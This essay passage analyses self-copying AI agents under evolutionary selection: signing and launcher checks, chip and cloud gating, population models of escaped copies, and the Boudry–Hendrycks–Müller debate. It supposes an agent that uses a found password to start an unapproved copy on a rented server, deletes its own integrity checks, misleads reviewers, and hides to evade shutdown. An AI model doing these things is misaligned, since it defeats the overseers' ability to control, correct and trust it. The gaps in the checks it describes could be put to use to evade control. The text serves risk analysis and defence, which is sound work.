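Those rates don't show whether the models failed on the same tasks, which is what matters most when one model reviews another. The company can measure this by giving several models the same notes, including some known to be bad, and counting how often they all miss the same bad one. It can also use different kinds of reviewers. In the experiment with signed requirements, ordinary code caught 78.7 percent of Qwen3-8B's bad decisions, while a language model with the same information caught 59 percent and raised more false alarms. Code is also unaffected by persuasive wording, although it can't judge advice.

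This variety doesn't have to come from imperfect copying. The company could sign two versions of its coding agent, built on different models, and fix the share of each at half. Every copy would still match its parent exactly, and because the shares are fixed, neither version could displace the other. The company would have to test and maintain two agents instead of one, but if it found that one version was misleading reviewers, it could stop that version and keep half of its agents working.

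## Copies that escape the checks, and how selection acts on them

The company's launcher and key service can refuse a bad copy because nothing starts on the company's servers without them. Suppose the coding agent finds a password for a rented server that the company doesn't manage. It downloads an open-weight model there, adds its own notes and scaffold, and starts the program. Comparing this copy with the company's manifest would show that nobody had approved it, but nobody on that server makes the comparison, so the copy runs.

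### Who can refuse a copy

Anyone who has the signed manifest can recognise an altered copy, but only whoever controls the machine can keep it from running.

| Where the check runs | Who can switch it off | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | The agent, or anyone who can edit its files | An altered copy that lacks the check |
| In the host's launcher | The host's owner | Copies on other people's machines |
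| At a cloud provider | The provider | Copies on private computers and at other providers |
| In the chip | The chip's maker, or anyone who breaks the chip's protection | Copies on chips without the check |

A check inside the agent can catch accidental damage, but an agent that edits its own scaffold can delete the check. Selection would favour agents that deleted it, because they could copy themselves faster. If making a copy takes an hour, including seven minutes to hash the weights, an agent without the check takes 53 minutes and makes about 13 percent more copies in the same time.

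The host's launcher doesn't have this weakness as long as the agent can't edit it. But the host's owner decides whether to use a launcher, and the software company can't install one on a stranger's server.

A cloud provider can refuse a copy that its customer would accept. If the coding agent obtained the administrator's password and switched off the company's launcher, a check by the provider would still stop the altered copy. However, providers can't easily see which models their customers run, and confidential computing is designed to hide this from them, so the provider would have to demand an attestation report that covers the weights. An agent that one provider turns away can also try another.

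### Weights whose owner wants no check

A developer that publishes its weights can no longer refuse copies. The signature lets users confirm that their files are genuine, but someone who wants to alter the model can ignore it. Revoking the signature affects only launchers that check for revocations. The same limits apply to stolen weights once the thief has a decrypted copy.

Cloud providers could keep a list of stolen or dangerous models and refuse any file whose hash is on it. But the owner could get past this check by changing a single weight, because the altered file would have a different hash. Hashes are much better at confirming that a file is an approved one, so to keep altered versions out, a provider would need to keep a list of approved models and refuse everything else.

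That list would be very long. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1.86 million Hugging Face models that Laufer and colleagues studied would take 310,000 hours, or about 155 years of full-time work for one person, and people would keep uploading new ones.

### Chips and clouds that run only approved models

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels want central control over the copying of AI systems. In April 2026 they published a warning about AI systems that can evolve. They recommend that human control over the reproduction of these systems be "absolute and complete", according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, calls for measures that "gate replication" and treat variants of a model as genetic material.

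Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn this into more specific rules for developers of high-impact agents. Every variant of an agent would carry a revocable signature. No agent could acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision. These rules are a proposal in a scientific journal, not a regulation, and they don't specify which machines would have to refuse an unsigned agent.

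A chip could block unsigned models. Its maker would build in a public key, and the chip would hash each model and run it only if the holder of the matching secret key had signed that hash. Game consoles have long checked software this way. NVIDIA's GPU attestation doesn't do this, because it doesn't cover the model's weights.

The main technical objection is that a chip has no simple way to recognise a language model. Running one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which many scientific programs also do. An owner could load the weights disguised as data for another program. A chip that refused every unsigned program would prevent this, but people who write their own software couldn't use it.

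Even a perfect chip would not affect the hardware people already own. The TV boxes in Anthropic's tests, for example, ran a language model without needing anyone's approval. Newer chips could also have flaws like those researchers have found in other trusted hardware.

Another objection is political. Whoever held the signing key could decide which models everyone else may run, and could use this power against competitors or critics. Anyone who stole the key could also use it to approve any model.

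A rule that applied only to large cloud providers would avoid some of these problems. It would leave private computers unregulated while keeping unapproved large models off many of the machines that can run them at a useful speed. Few people have enough GPUs at home to run the software company's model, for example. Smaller models would still escape the rule, and they are improving.

### One unchecked copy in a million

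Suppose a population contains 999,999 checked copies and one unchecked variant, which leaves 10 percent more copies per generation than the others do. The ratio of the variant to the rest after *n* generations is:

(1 / 999,999) × 1.1ⁿ

The variant reaches half the population when this ratio is 1, so *n* = ln 999,999 / ln 1.1, or about 145 generations. If the agents copy themselves every hour, that takes about six days.

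For most of that time the variant is hard to find. After 50 generations it makes up about 0.012 percent of the population, so inspecting 1,000 random copies would give an 11 percent chance of seeing it. It doesn't reach 1 percent until generation 97, but it reaches half the population only 48 generations later.

A check that blocks nine out of ten escapes delays the variants' spread to half the population by only 24 generations, or one day at hourly copying. A single escaped variant takes 145 generations to reach that share, while ten escaping at the start would take 121. Reducing the variant's advantage from 10 percent to 1 percent delays the spread far more, because a single variant then needs about 1,390 generations.

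The calculation also leaves out luck. By the rule of thumb Yudkowsky used for mutations, a single copy with a 10 percent advantage has only about a 20 percent chance of taking over a population of constant size. But if ten such variants escape at different times, the chance that at least one takes over is about 89 percent.

### A population that leaks

Escapes are unlikely to happen only once. The number of unchecked copies in the next generation depends on four quantities:

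U(next) = m × U + q × N

- U is the number of unchecked copies now.
- N is the number of checked copies.
- q is the leak rate, the average number of new unchecked copies that each checked copy produces per generation.
- m is the average number of unchecked copies that each existing one leaves in the next generation, including itself if it is still running.

If there are a million checked copies (N) and the leak rate (q) is 0.0001, then 100 new unchecked copies appear in each generation. Suppose m is 0.8. Starting from zero, the number of unchecked copies (U) rises to 100, then 180, then 244, and settles at 500, where the unchecked population loses 100 copies per generation and gains 100 new ones. In general, U settles at qN / (1 − m).

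If m is above 1, there is no such level. With an m of 1.1 and the same leak, there would be about 116,000 unchecked copies after 50 generations and 13.8 million after 100, if they don't run out of machines. Stopping the leak at that stage would make little difference, because even 500 copies would become a million in 80 generations with no further escapes.

Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, analyses the case where the checked population also grows. If N increases by 10 percent per generation and m is still 0.8, unchecked copies approach a fixed share of the checked population instead of settling at 500. That share is 0.0001 / (1.1 − 0.8), or one in 3,000. At 10 million checked copies, there are about 3,300 unchecked ones, and the number keeps rising. Yet every escaped lineage eventually dies out, so an investigator who followed a few of them could wrongly conclude that the problem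 was under control.

If each unchecked copy does some harm while it runs, the total harm keeps growing even when the number of unchecked copies stays steady. With an m of 0.8, each escape adds an average of five copies over time, counting a copy once for each generation in which it runs. Cadotte shows that the total number of copies, counted this way, is finite only if the total number of escapes is finite. Suppose 100 copies escape in the first generation, 50 in the second, 33 in the third, and so on. The number of unchecked copies falls towards zero, but the total harm grows without limit because 100 + 50 + 33 + … has no finite sum.

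### When the rates change

The average leak rate can rise even if no agent changes. Suppose the company has approved two versions of its agent, and version B leaks ten times as often as version A but is also copied more. As B replaces A, the average leak rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the steady number of unchecked copies rises from 500 to 5,000.

Unchecked agents can also raise each other's m. Cadotte describes two lineages, one of which might supply passwords while the other supplies storage. Alone, each shrinks by a quarter per generation, so a lineage that starts at a size of 1 falls to 0.013 after 15 generations. If both start at that size and support each other, their combined size grows from 2 to 128 over the same period. Testing each agent in isolation would miss this growth.

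Changing the rules for copying can have a similar effect. In another of Cadotte's examples, a service runs 100 coding agents in two pools. Each agent gets one attempt to create an approved successor, and at most three in four attempts succeed. Under rule A, only agents in pool 1 can have successors, which go into pool 2. Rule B swaps the two pools.

Under either rule alone, reproduction soon stops because the successors end up in the pool that isn't allowed to reproduce, and the average number of attempts is at most 175. But if a scheduler alternates between the rules, each new generation can reproduce in turn, and the average can reach 400. Every attempt is another chance for an unapproved successor to appear, so the company should test the sequence of rules it will actually use.

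### Removing copies that are already running

The company's checks lower q, and running fewer agents lowers N. Neither directly affects m, which depends on what happens to copies after they escape.

Suppose each unchecked copy makes an average of 0.6 new ones per generation, and defenders then shut down half of all unchecked copies. Then m is (1 + 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.8. Without the shutdowns, m would be 1.6.

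Checks by other hosts make it harder for escaped copies to spread. If they halve the number of new copies per existing copy to 0.3, m falls to 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the steady population falls from 500 to 286. But even if every other host refused unchecked agents, existing copies would still count towards the next generation. Without removal, m would therefore be 1, and the leak would add 100 copies per generation indefinitely. Only removal can bring m below 1, whether a defender shuts the copy down, its server rental expires or the machine breaks.

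Holding the population steady at 500 is also not enough, because its members can evolve. Suppose one unchecked copy in 10,000 changes its notes in a way that raises its m to 1.1. With 500 copies, this happens about once every 20 generations. If one in five of these variants survives its early generations, a lineage that keeps growing appears about once every 100 generations, or every four days if the agents copy themselves hourly. Cadotte compares this to a germ that spreads poorly in a new host species but infects it repeatedly until a better-adapted strain appears.

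Removing copies favours those that avoid removal. According to the HUN-REN Centre, the three researchers warn that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for ways to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a variant hides well enough to cut its chance of removal from 50 to 25 percent. Its m is then 1.6 × 0.75 = 1.2, so its numbers grow while those of the other copies shrink.

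If defenders shut down 90 percent of ordinary copies, the variant, with the same skill at hiding, would have a 45 percent chance of removal and an m of 0.88. It would have a much larger advantage over ordinary copies, whose m would be 0.16, but it would still die out, so this advantage isn't a reason to weaken removal. Imperfect control can contain an unchecked population, but only if it keeps m below 1 for even the best evaders. The defenders' margin shrinks whenever a copy finds a better way to hide.

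### Selfish agents and domesticated ones

Selection makes some agents more numerous, but researchers disagree about whether it will also make them dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it will, because competition between companies and between countries will let natural selection shape AI, and natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour. A selfish agent in this sense pursues its own interests with little regard for people.

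Hendrycks argues that selection can favor selfish agents even if no one builds them on purpose. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so it will tend to get better results. Companies then copy whatever gets results. Some developers may build considerate agents, but he expects less considerate ones to outcompete them.

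In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but don't think this makes them selfish. Dogs meet the same conditions, and breeders have made most of them gentle by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release.

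Boudry and Friederich also dispute that competition makes products dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) applies similar reasoning to rival governments, which may want deadly weapons but not weapons that turn on their makers. However, Boudry and Friederich don't equate domesticated with safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill.

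Their reply is less convincing about deception. They argue that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness from its breeders. For deception to evolve, each generation would have to be slightly worse than the last without the designers responding, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this. But designers can't respond to changes they don't notice, such as agents gradually getting better at misleading reviewers because reviewers' scores decide which agents get signed. The first agent needs only a slight tendency to overstate the quality of its work in its reports, not selfish goals.

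Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about agents that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision. They expect such agents to become dangerous if they compete for computers and money over many generations. An escaped copy of the coding agent would be in this position, unlike the copies that the company's launcher starts.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the goals and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. The researchers doubt that breeding AI is as safe as the comparison with dogs suggests. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect whether people can control the animals, but AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people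 and escape.

Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and that these now play far better than any human but are no harder to control. So greater ability doesn't always bring a desire to escape. But chess programs are weak evidence about agents whose work people have to judge, because a coding agent, unlike a chess program, can get a better score by misleading the person who keeps the score.

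Open-weight models are harder to classify. Boudry quotes the three researchers' argument that copying and changing these models takes few resources, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They think this resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry sees it as breeding by many people at once, which is how most dog breeds and medieval crops arose, and expects people with different preferences to select for different traits in AI.

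Boudry is right about a hobbyist who picks the version that writes the best stories, but the hobbyist controls reproduction only as long as the agent can't start copies elsewhere. If it can, the number of copies depends partly on how well it finds machines, whatever its owner prefers, so a model can be domesticated on one computer and feral on another with the same weights.

In July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had also published the original warning, published a short version of Boudry's criticism and a reply. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will be able to judge them only by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests. They don't attribute this to evolution,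 but they think it could make an ecosystem scenario possible. They would rather regulate before there is proof when the worst outcome is the collapse of society.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This is true, but one bad dog can't cause a catastrophe. The software company would need about three million test tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million tasks. A million copies each doing one task a day would hit that failure about once a day.

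Boudry has a stronger case against relying on precaution alone, since avoiding a technology can also cause harm. For example, opposition to nuclear energy led to more air pollution from fossil fuels. This objection applies more to a proposal to control all copying of AI, which would also stop a great deal of harmless work, than to a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which Boudry supports.

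They also disagree about what would happen after a release. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good and well-behaved AI helps hunt down the rest. But the comparison is reassuring partly because computer viruses hardly evolve. Agents that rewrite their own notes would adapt to defenses without needing a human programmer.

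It is uncertain how quickly escaped copies would adapt. Boudry suggests in one essay that blind selection would need thousands of generations to produce a drive for self-preservation, and in another that it would need millions of rounds. At one generation per hour, 5,000 generations would take about seven months and a million would take 114 years. Deliberate changes could shorten either period.

### Recognising a system that could evolve

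The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to enforce unless someone can measure it. Rana and Singh therefore propose assessing each AI system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances.
- Prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist from one instance to the next.
- Something changes those parts, such as rewriting or fine-tuning.
- Rewards, test scores, market success or the ability to avoid removal affect which variants survive.
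- It can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser or cloud services.

They would also require developers to keep records of descent for prompts, memories and tools as well as models. The list is useful because it doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is or whether it wants anything. It has no numerical limits yet, so two assessors could disagree about how much of each property is too much.

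The software company's coding agent has all five properties. The company can remove the second on its own servers by starting every copy from the same signed files and notes. On the rented server, nobody would replace the notes, so the copy there would keep all five.
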